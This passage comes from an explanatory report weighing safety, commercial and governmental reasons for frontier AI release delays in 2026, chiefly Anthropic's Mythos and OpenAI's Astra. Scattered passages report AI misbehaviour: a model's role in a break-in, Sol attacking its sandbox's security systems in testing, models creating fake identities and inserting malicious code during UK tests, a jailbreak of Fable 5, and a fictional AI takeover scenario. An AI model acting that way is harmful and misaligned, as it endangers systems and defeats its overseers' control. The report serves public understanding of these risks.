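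In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse. It had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* quotes Anthropic as saying its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June. But the framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, so outsiders had no published standard to check this sudden change against.

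Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 came with protections that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Claude Mythos 5 with some of those protections removed. The public got a model of that class 105 days after internal use began in February.

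Anthropic's choice of which abilities to restrict is strong evidence for the safety explanation. It restricted hacking and biology in the public version, but that version was still better at ordinary work than any model the company had previously put on general sale. Better software and office work is what threatens people's jobs, so a firm that wanted to spare the public a shock would have held back those abilities first. The evidence from the preceding 105 days is less clear, because Anthropic had then withheld the whole model, including abilities that posed no special danger.

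A government order soon interrupted access to both versions. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations and released two further updates. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the most recent arrangement, in which security teams and life scientists can apply for access through verification programmes. The price has fallen from $25 to $8 per million tokens (small pieces of text) that a customer sends, and from $125 to $40 per million that the model produces. The general version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with more safeguards. The public loses very little on one set of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

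Commercial pressure has also affected the safeguards. After customers complained that the first versions refused too many legitimate requests, Anthropic issued updates in early September that intervened 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* connected Anthropic's friendlier tone with its plan to go public. Fewer interventions could mean that the safeguards had become more accurate or that Anthropic was more willing to take risks.

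### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI slowed the development of its model as well as the release, pausing training for two weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face. An unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated had a key role in the break-in, according to Fortune; Astra played no part. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume.

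The finding of 6 August about Astra itself depended on how OpenAI's framework defines Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, but after several days of strong results it could not rule this out. It promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* described this as what might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically over hacking. Anthropic had already withheld a model for that reason, but had not announced a pause in development.

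OpenAI's precautions used computing power and delayed its own research. On 18 August the company reported that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Many Astra projects remained suspended while engineers moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. This information comes from OpenAI itself, but a firm that only wanted to postpone a launch would have had no reason to hold up its own research.

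On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous top model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown weaknesses in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

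OpenAI published results for the safeguards too. In tests that used tricks to get around the models' rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Another test, based on the July incident, gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of trials when its usual protections were off, and Astra never did.

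Based on these findings, OpenAI planned to make Astra broadly available soon, with safeguards that it expected to block some legitimate work at first. A programme called Daybreak Blue would later give more defenders the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, which would initially be limited to a small group of testers. The first organisations got Astra two days later, four weeks after the August finding.

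It is debatable whether OpenAI strictly followed its framework, which required it to halt development at Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI held back its largest training run until new requirements were in place, but continued smaller-scale work. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it promised a revision, and two weeks later it approved Astra for release under the existing framework.

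A few days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The two leading firms had both just disclosed hacking incidents, yet they publicly reached opposite conclusions, which a secret pact to slow down together would not explain well.

OpenAI may also have had its employees in mind. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. A pause that reassures researchers about a real danger is still a safety measure, even if the motive is fear of a backlash among staff, and it has little to do with getting the public used to AI.

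### The safety argument against delaying release

Some people who worry about AI think that holding models back from the public makes the world less safe. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, notes that a developer's staff can use a model long before outsiders do. If that model does AI research, it helps build its successor and may pass on harmful goals. This dangerous step happens inside the company, before the developer considers whether to release the successor.

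The essay illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI system automates research within a company in late 2027 and builds a successor with goals its makers did not intend. By December, company and government leaders defer to the successor. A later system kills off humanity in 2030, but people would have had to intervene several years earlier, and a safety check before public release would have come much too late.

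Delay also widens the gap between internal and public models, which leaves society less time to understand what AI can do and gives the developer more power in the meantime. Independent researchers can't study the newest systems or use them for safety work. The essay argues that limited schemes such as Project Glasswing provide few of the benefits of public release, and that it would have been better for Anthropic to release Mythos soon after training it. It tentatively recommends that a firm not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use.

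The main argument for delay is that a model able to break into major operating systems helps criminals as soon as it is released, while the people who maintain those systems need weeks or months to repair them. The author accepted that delay probably reduces this kind of danger in the short term, but expected that benefit to fade and considered the risk of catastrophe from models at Mythos's level quite low. The author thought the biggest drawback of release may be that rivals can use the model for their research or train their own systems on its answers, which would speed up the whole field.

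A company can also inform outsiders about a model while delaying its release. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for a model it was not selling, and outside testers, including government organisations, had examined the model. The public usually learns much less about an unreleased model. However, readers of a system card cannot discover problems that its authors missed.

The objection applies much more to Mythos Preview than to Astra. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview throughout the months when the public could not, which is what the essay warns against. OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra and postponed a large training run, so it came close to meeting the author's condition.

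### Signs of a safety decision

The most useful sign that a delay is a safety measure is a threshold the firm published before it had the model, because the firm cannot have invented the rule to excuse a delay it wanted for some other reason. OpenAI's definition of Critical was 16 months old when the company applied it to Astra. Anthropic had no such threshold for hacking when it withheld Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had none of any kind in 2019.

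Published tests support the claim that a delay is for safety only if they measure the danger the firm has named. The Astra tests did, and there is some outside evidence that models of this kind are hard to contain. Axios reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the 19 actions were by Mythos 5, the successor to the model Anthropic had withheld.

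The safeguard should also match the danger, and should determine when the delay ends. Both firms restricted hacking while releasing most other abilities, and both said that improved safeguards had made release possible. Neither has made it easy to check how good those safeguards had to be. OpenAI's framework calls for a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but OpenAI did not give that level when it announced that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests. Other layers of protection might have caught the roughly one in twelve that Astra did not refuse, but an outsider cannot tell whether Astra comfortably met the requirement or OpenAI accepted the best result it could get.

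Each firm also writes its own rules, runs most of its own tests and makes the final decision. Both are preparing to sell shares, and some critics regard their warnings as marketing. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewer will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it made the right decisions. Neither firm has published the internal discussions that would show how it weighed the danger against the cost of serving the model or the timing of a share sale.

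## The case that delays are commercial decisions

A firm may hold back a safe model because releasing it would lose money. The firm may lack the chips to serve customers, the product may not work well yet, or rivals may copy it. None of these reasons involves worry about public reaction or coordination with a competitor, so if they account for most delays, the popular belief explains few of them.

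### Chips, costs and unfinished products

AI firms use the same kinds of chips to train models, run experiments and answer customers. Demand for these chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to *Our latest work* (2026), a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than half of the company's revenue for that period. A popular new model can therefore take chips away from existing products or from training its successor.

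On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to subscribers who paid $200 a month and made those who paid $20 wait. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models, and would add tens of thousands the following week. Subscribers on the $20 plan got the model about a week after those on the $200 plan.

On 4 April 2025 Altman postponed GPT-5 by "a few months", saying that OpenAI had found a way to make the model much better than planned, was struggling to combine all the parts smoothly, and wanted enough capacity for the expected demand. GPT-5 came out that August. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers could not improve it enough. Behemoth was apparently a disappointment, so a firm's refusal to release a model does not necessarily mean that the model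 is extraordinary.

A model can also be too expensive to serve. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. Less than seven weeks later it introduced GPT-4.1, which it described as similar or better on many important tasks, for $2 and $8. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers in July. If OpenAI had released only the cheaper model, a later leak would have revealed a powerful system that the company had withheld because it was too expensive to run.

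### Whether it pays to wait for lower costs

AI gets cheaper so quickly that waiting to release a capability looks attractive. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which is about 19% a month or 47% a quarter. The estimate is based on the cheapest way of reaching each score at different dates, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

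In a hypothetical example, a firm spends 90 cents to serve each query to its model and charges customers $1. Customers would make 100 million queries a month. The table shows what happens if the cost falls at Epoch AI's rate.

| Month | Cost per query | Profit per query if the price stays at $1 | Profit per query if the price falls as fast as the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 cents | 10.0 cents | 10.0 cents |
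| 2 | 72.7 cents | 27.3 cents | 8.1 cents |
| 3 | 58.7 cents | 41.3 cents | 6.5 cents |
| 4 | 47.4 cents | 52.6 cents | 5.3 cents |

If the cost falls whether or not the model is on sale, a firm that waits three months and still charges $1 gives up about $79 million in profit from those months. It will earn about 53 cents per query when it launches, instead of 10, but it would have earned the same in the fourth month if it had launched at the start. If a tenth of its customers also go to a rival and stay there, it loses about $5 million more in the fourth month, and a larger amount in each later month as the cost continues to fall.

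Waiting makes more sense if the firm would lose money on each query. If each query initially cost $1.50 to serve, an immediate launch would lose about $69 million over the first three months, which the firm could weigh against the value of the customers it might lose by waiting. A shortage of chips can justify a delay even when the new model is profitable. If each query took the place of one on an older product that earned 30 cents, the firm would do better to wait about two months, until the new model earned more than that per query. A chip shortage is therefore a better commercial explanation for delay than high costs alone.

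Prices fall too, and if they fall as fast as costs, the profit per query halves in three months. A firm that delays a release would then lose sales and gain nothing. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% in a quarter, and suggested that firms can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. A firm that waits may miss its only chance to charge that premium. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, pointed out that investors have let AI firms subsidise their users, so part of the decline may reflect larger losses rather than cheaper technology.

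The estimate also compares successive models, and any one model may get cheaper much more slowly. A firm may never get the cost of its large, expensive model down to 47 cents, because the model that offers the same ability at that price may be a different one, perhaps a rival's. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the annual decline that range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the measure and the level of performance.

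A delay of several months would probably be expensive for Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. A firm that held back a model for three months would use up most of its lead over these free alternatives before earning anything from the model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly concluded, from the progress of models that run on a home computer, that firms can hardly keep a market advantage unless they continue to improve their models or offer better services around them.

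### Copying, selected customers and the law

Rivals can train their own models on a better model's answers, which gives a firm a reason to limit who can use its best model. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that these customers probably include other AI developers that train on Claude's responses. Anthropic would have to give up some revenue to stop them.

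A limited preview makes copying harder because the firm knows who its users are. Anthropic may have welcomed this side effect of withholding Mythos Preview, but it gave hacking as its reason, and no published record shows that copying influenced the decision. Fear of copying could also explain why a firm would want to use a model only for its own research. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A model that speeds up research is valuable even if nobody pays to use it. But a firm can usually sell such a model as well, unless it is short of chips or fears that buyers will learn too much from it.

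Firms can also sell first to the customers who will pay most and lower the price later. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its most expensive plan, although the chip shortage was reason enough for that. Mythos Preview fits this pattern less well. Anthropic charged a high price, but it offered the selected organisations usage credits and chose them for the software they maintained. Many of them were also very large companies that any AI firm would like as customers, so Anthropic may still have gained commercially.

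Laws can delay a product in one region and leave it on sale in another. Meta launched its AI assistant in 41 European countries in March 2025, about 18 months after its American debut, and blamed Europe's complex regulatory system. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic has warned investors about AI laws that change quickly and differ between jurisdictions. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it also warned them that people might sue it over harm its models cause and that its insurance might not be adequate. The risk of lawsuits is a reason to delay a model everywhere, but a regional delay is much easier to identify because people in other countries are already using the product.

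### "Too dangerous to release" as marketing

Some critics suspect that a firm calls a model too dangerous to release because this is good advertising. The suspicion was familiar enough by April 2026 for the BBC to publish an article under the title *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. The argument has four premises:

1. People who hear that a model is dangerous conclude that it is powerful.
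2. The firm profits from that belief.
3. The firm exaggerates the danger.
4. The firm withholds the model for the sake of the publicity.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) defends the idea that making a model sound dangerous also makes it sound powerful. It points out that firms publish system cards voluntarily, and suggests that frightening stories in them may be "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is the story of how GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. OpenAI's system card left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, which made the model seem more independent than it was. The writer Yuval Noah Harari and others later repeated the story.

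It is harder to establish whether a firm profits from such stories. The news site The State of AI argued that for five years warnings about extinction had done Anthropic little harm and had distinguished it from competitors. Anthropic's reputation for safety had also attracted at least one researcher, Jacob Coxon, who has since left. Scientific American reported that sceptics suspect Anthropic of wanting to draw regulators' attention to frontier AI while it continues racing to develop it. Critics also charge that an antitrust exemption would entrench the leading firms. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the quarter in which it announced Mythos Preview, but most customers could not buy a model of that class until June, and nobody has shown that the announcement increased sales of its other models.

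The charge of exaggeration is stronger against claims that AI will soon improve itself than against claims about hacking, which outsiders can test more directly. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that AI writing more of Anthropic's code showed that the technology was helpful, but was not "a great leap". Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Both were responding to claims about self-improvement, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview over hacking.

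In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The result shows that Anthropic had not invented the danger, but it does not establish that the model could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no active defenders. Partner organisations also found thousands of serious flaws with the model, which is further evidence that the danger is real, although Anthropic reported that total itself.

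The remaining claim, that the firm withheld the model for publicity, is the weakest part of the argument. A firm can get publicity by announcing that its model is dangerous and then selling it anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Refusing to sell makes the warning more believable, but most of the attention comes in the first few days, while the lost sales increase every week. Marketing is therefore a reasonable explanation for the tone of an announcement but a poor one for a delay of several months.

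Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's questions about the charge that it overstates what its systems can do. Its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, partly addresses the charge. The State of AI noted that a company is legally liable for what it tells investors about its risks, so a warning there has a different weight from one in a blog post. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, while its rival SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. However, long lists of risks are common in such documents and can protect a company if investors later sue.

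TheZvi thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in its filing, to sound like a normal company. If that is right, Anthropic did not think fear would help it sell shares, though it could still think that fear helps it sell software.

### The share offerings

The money at stake in Anthropic's stock market listing gave the company reasons both to look responsible and to release models quickly. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and its existing shareholders sold shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The first trade was at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion.

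Fear of accidents gives AI firms a commercial reason to make their models safe, but it does not require them to withhold harmless abilities until people get used to them. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, including a competitor's, could damage the industry's reputation and provoke "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". This is unusually direct evidence that backlash matters to a leading firm, but the backlash Anthropic describes would follow an accident.

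Investors may not pay extra for caution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this structure could lead some investors to value it less. Anthropic said it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI, but also said the returns on its safety spending were unclear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026) reported that the summer's alarming incidents did not appear to put off prospective investors.

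The pressure to release models is easier to measure. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that Anthropic described new models as the source of growth in customer usage and revenue, and a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. He had not asked for a halt, so the release did not contradict him, but it shows how little his call for pacing had changed the release schedule by then.

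Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The $69.8 billion is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at the pace of its third quarter. Much of this cost is fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models. When chips are scarce, a firm may delay a release because it can't serve everyone. Once the chips it has promised to pay for arrive, it will be under pressure to find paying customers to use them.

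Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back. It compares the AI race with Boeing's effort to catch up with Airbus, which led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. On this view, a company preparing to sell shares is more likely to release a model too early than too late.

Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to demand faster releases. Its seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he postponed the pretraining of the next model. The postponement is some evidence that he meant it, but it will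 not reduce Anthropic's sales until that model would have been ready.

OpenAI postponed its share offering, and its explanation changed over time. When it filed confidentially in June 2026, it said the offering might take a while because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after an initial rise. In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027, though it might list sooner if business went well. She added that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

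Altman gave safety as the reason for delaying OpenAI's listing only in September. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. The concern may well have been sincere after a summer of hacking incidents, and it may have ruled out an earlier listing. But OpenAI had been leaning towards 2027 for business reasons since June, and its losses had grown in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Safety was at most an additional reason for a delay that was already likely.

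### Telling the motives apart

A firm can have both safety and commercial reasons for the same delay, and both can be sincere. Suppose a model needs two months of work on safeguards, but the firm won't have enough chips for four months. The firm releases the model after four months and tells the public that it took time to make the model safe. This is true, but the shortage of chips set the date. If the safeguards had taken six months, they would have set the date instead, though the firm's motives would have been the same.

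The length of a delay is a poor guide to its cause. The public waited 105 days for a model of the Mythos class, and the cost of a given level of performance falls by about half in that time at Epoch AI's average rate of decline. The release date is therefore consistent with waiting for either safeguards or lower costs. A release prompted by a rival is also ambiguous, because the firm may want to win back customers or may reason that withholding a dangerous ability no longer protects anyone once a competitor is selling it.

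Dated internal records would be more useful, because they could show when the safety staff approved the model, when enough chips became available, and when managers considered the product finished. If the chips were ready in June but safety approval came in August, just before the release, the firm was waiting for the approval. Without such records, outsiders can look at what the firm gave up. OpenAI used scarce computing power to monitor its research during the Astra delay, which a firm delaying only for lack of chips would have had reason to avoid. Anthropic still withholds some hacking abilities from ordinary customers of a model it already sells them. The product is finished and Anthropic has the chips to serve those customers, so cost or capacity can't easily explain the restriction.

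## Delays that governments asked for or imposed

In June 2026 the US government intervened twice to limit access to frontier models. Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after releasing them, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations first instead of to everyone, as it had planned. Neither company wanted the delay, so a safety framework or a shortage of chips can't explain it. Both companies also dealt privately with officials, which makes these cases closer to the popular belief than delays that a firm chose alone.

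### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but decided not to because he thought it would harm American competitiveness, according to Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Under the order, government agencies use classified tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government up to 30 days to assess it before sharing it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually waits longer, because general release tends to follow the partner stage. If a firm handed over a model on 1 September, shared it with partners on 1 October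 and let them test it for three weeks, the public would get it about seven weeks after the government did. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the review in their release plans.

None of this is compulsory. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order explicitly states it is not intended to create a licensing, preclearance or permit system for AI models.

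Outsiders may not know that a review is under way, however. According to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, the tests that define a covered model are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems, decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

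The order against Anthropic had a different legal basis. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the risk analysts at RANE (2026). American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so such an order can apply to staff in a Californian office. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

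Anthropic disclosed the directive the same day. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of Anthropic's account, officials were concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that would let people use Fable 5 for restricted cybersecurity tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said officials had not given it detailed written support for their position. A US official confirmed that the directive existed. Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls in this way.

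The events leading up to the order are less certain. RANE wrote that the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon to the administration about the jailbreak, and that the White House was worried about Chinese access to the model. Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, relays an Axios report that officials had already tried and failed to block the release of Mythos 5. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* cites unofficial sources who said that Anthropic had refused a request to disable the model temporarily, and mentions analysts who attributed the dispute partly to politics. These last two accounts are second-hand and deserve little weight. If they are right, officials turned to export law after persuasion failed.

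Amazon's reported role is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI firms protect one another. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, but it also builds its own models. Companies in a pact to manage the pace of releases would be unlikely to want one member to take evidence against another to the White House.

The government doesn't seem to have planned well for the consequences. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), the NSA's own red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

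The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned a few days later, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The public lost access to Fable 5 for a little over two weeks, much less than the 105-day delay caused by Anthropic's own decision.

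### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff at a question-and-answer session that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this. The Information reported it the next day, citing two people familiar with the matter. In a memo, Altman wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder, and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

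Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

In its own account, published with the preview on 26 June, OpenAI wrote that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It did not say whether officials had approved these partners or only received a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies, and Altman confirmed this on X, so the reports of case-by-case approval were correct. SmarterX quotes him as calling a required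 period for extra testing "not a bad idea" but adding, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Neither OpenAI nor the government named the customers or gave the criteria.

No known law required any of this. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI linked the limited rollout to the June executive order, but officials had not yet written the order's framework for vetting models when they asked for the delay. OpenAI could formally have declined, but by the time Altman told his staff, the government had already used export law against the company's closest rival. The Decoder saw the case as reason to doubt that the review was really voluntary.

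OpenAI's safety framework did not require the restriction. The strongest version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one, and OpenAI judged it to be below the Critical threshold. The company had used 700,000 GPU hours to look for weaknesses in its own system and planned two more weeks of testing by people, so some of the wait may have been useful to it anyway. But Altman said the original plan was an open launch.

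OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month before the preview, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. Axios reported that the company had thought it might need to stagger the release but did not expect such severe limits. The administration ended the restriction on 7 July by clearing a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI scheduled general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

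In this case, a firm and a government coordinated to hold back a finished model, GPT-5.6, and for a short time they kept this from the public. The stated reason was security, and the firm publicly complained about the terms. The reports contain no evidence that officials wanted to give people time to get used to the model.

### The cryptography request

The events of December 2026 involved a longer period of secrecy and concerned encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank payments, messages and passwords private. They seem odd compared with what Anthropic had done in the summer.

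On 28 July Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents that was meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but it worked only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use. Neither attack affected any system in operation, so publishing them let cryptographers check the results without giving criminals anything to use.

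The later findings did affect encryption methods in use. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private discussions had been under way since the summer. The administration asked the firms to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

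The public heard about all this in pieces, within about a week:

- On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers said it was not practical.
- On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. It wrote that frontier AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some systems in use, a passage that Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces. Eight large technology companies endorsed the call.
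- On Thursday 3 December, the New York Times reported the request for a pause, citing people familiar with the matter.
- On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement.

The request was some weeks old by then. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that it came before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, and that neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request. The evidence for the discovery is better than the evidence for the request. HeadTopics reported that Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid.

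In the joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website, the two companies said they had limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to both commercial and internal models so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards withhold a narrow AI capability from customers, and the firms announced them publicly.

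They did not announce a pause or mention that the NSA had asked for one. They defended their tests as a way to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads very much like a reply to the NSA. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the statement to mean that encryption tests were continuing. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the firms had paused. The statement would be true if they had stopped for a few weeks and resumed, or had moved the work to a small team as the NSA reportedly wanted.

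Anthropic's announcement of 30 November came after the date the New York Times gives for the request, so the request cannot have stopped all publication. The most likely reason that some attacks were published and others withheld is that the July and November attacks threatened nothing that people rely on today, while the undisclosed ones concern systems that will take months or years to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

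Public reaction played a part in this episode. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the problem facing officials and firms as how to warn people without causing panic or helping adversaries. Cryptocurrencies had plunged that week, and one US official assured the reporters that nobody needed to hoard food. On 5 December the administration issued a statement alongside the companies', and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the firms of their promises in the White House accord signed in September.

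This is the closest the events of 2026 come to the popular belief, because the firms and officials who had kept the findings quiet were concerned about public calm, among other things. But their concern about panic shows mainly in how they worded the warnings in the final week. They reportedly kept the findings secret before then to keep the methods from China and to allow time for repairs, and the companies wrote that they had urged the government to move quickly. The firms and officials were also withholding a method of attack, and getting used to such a method does not make the public safer.

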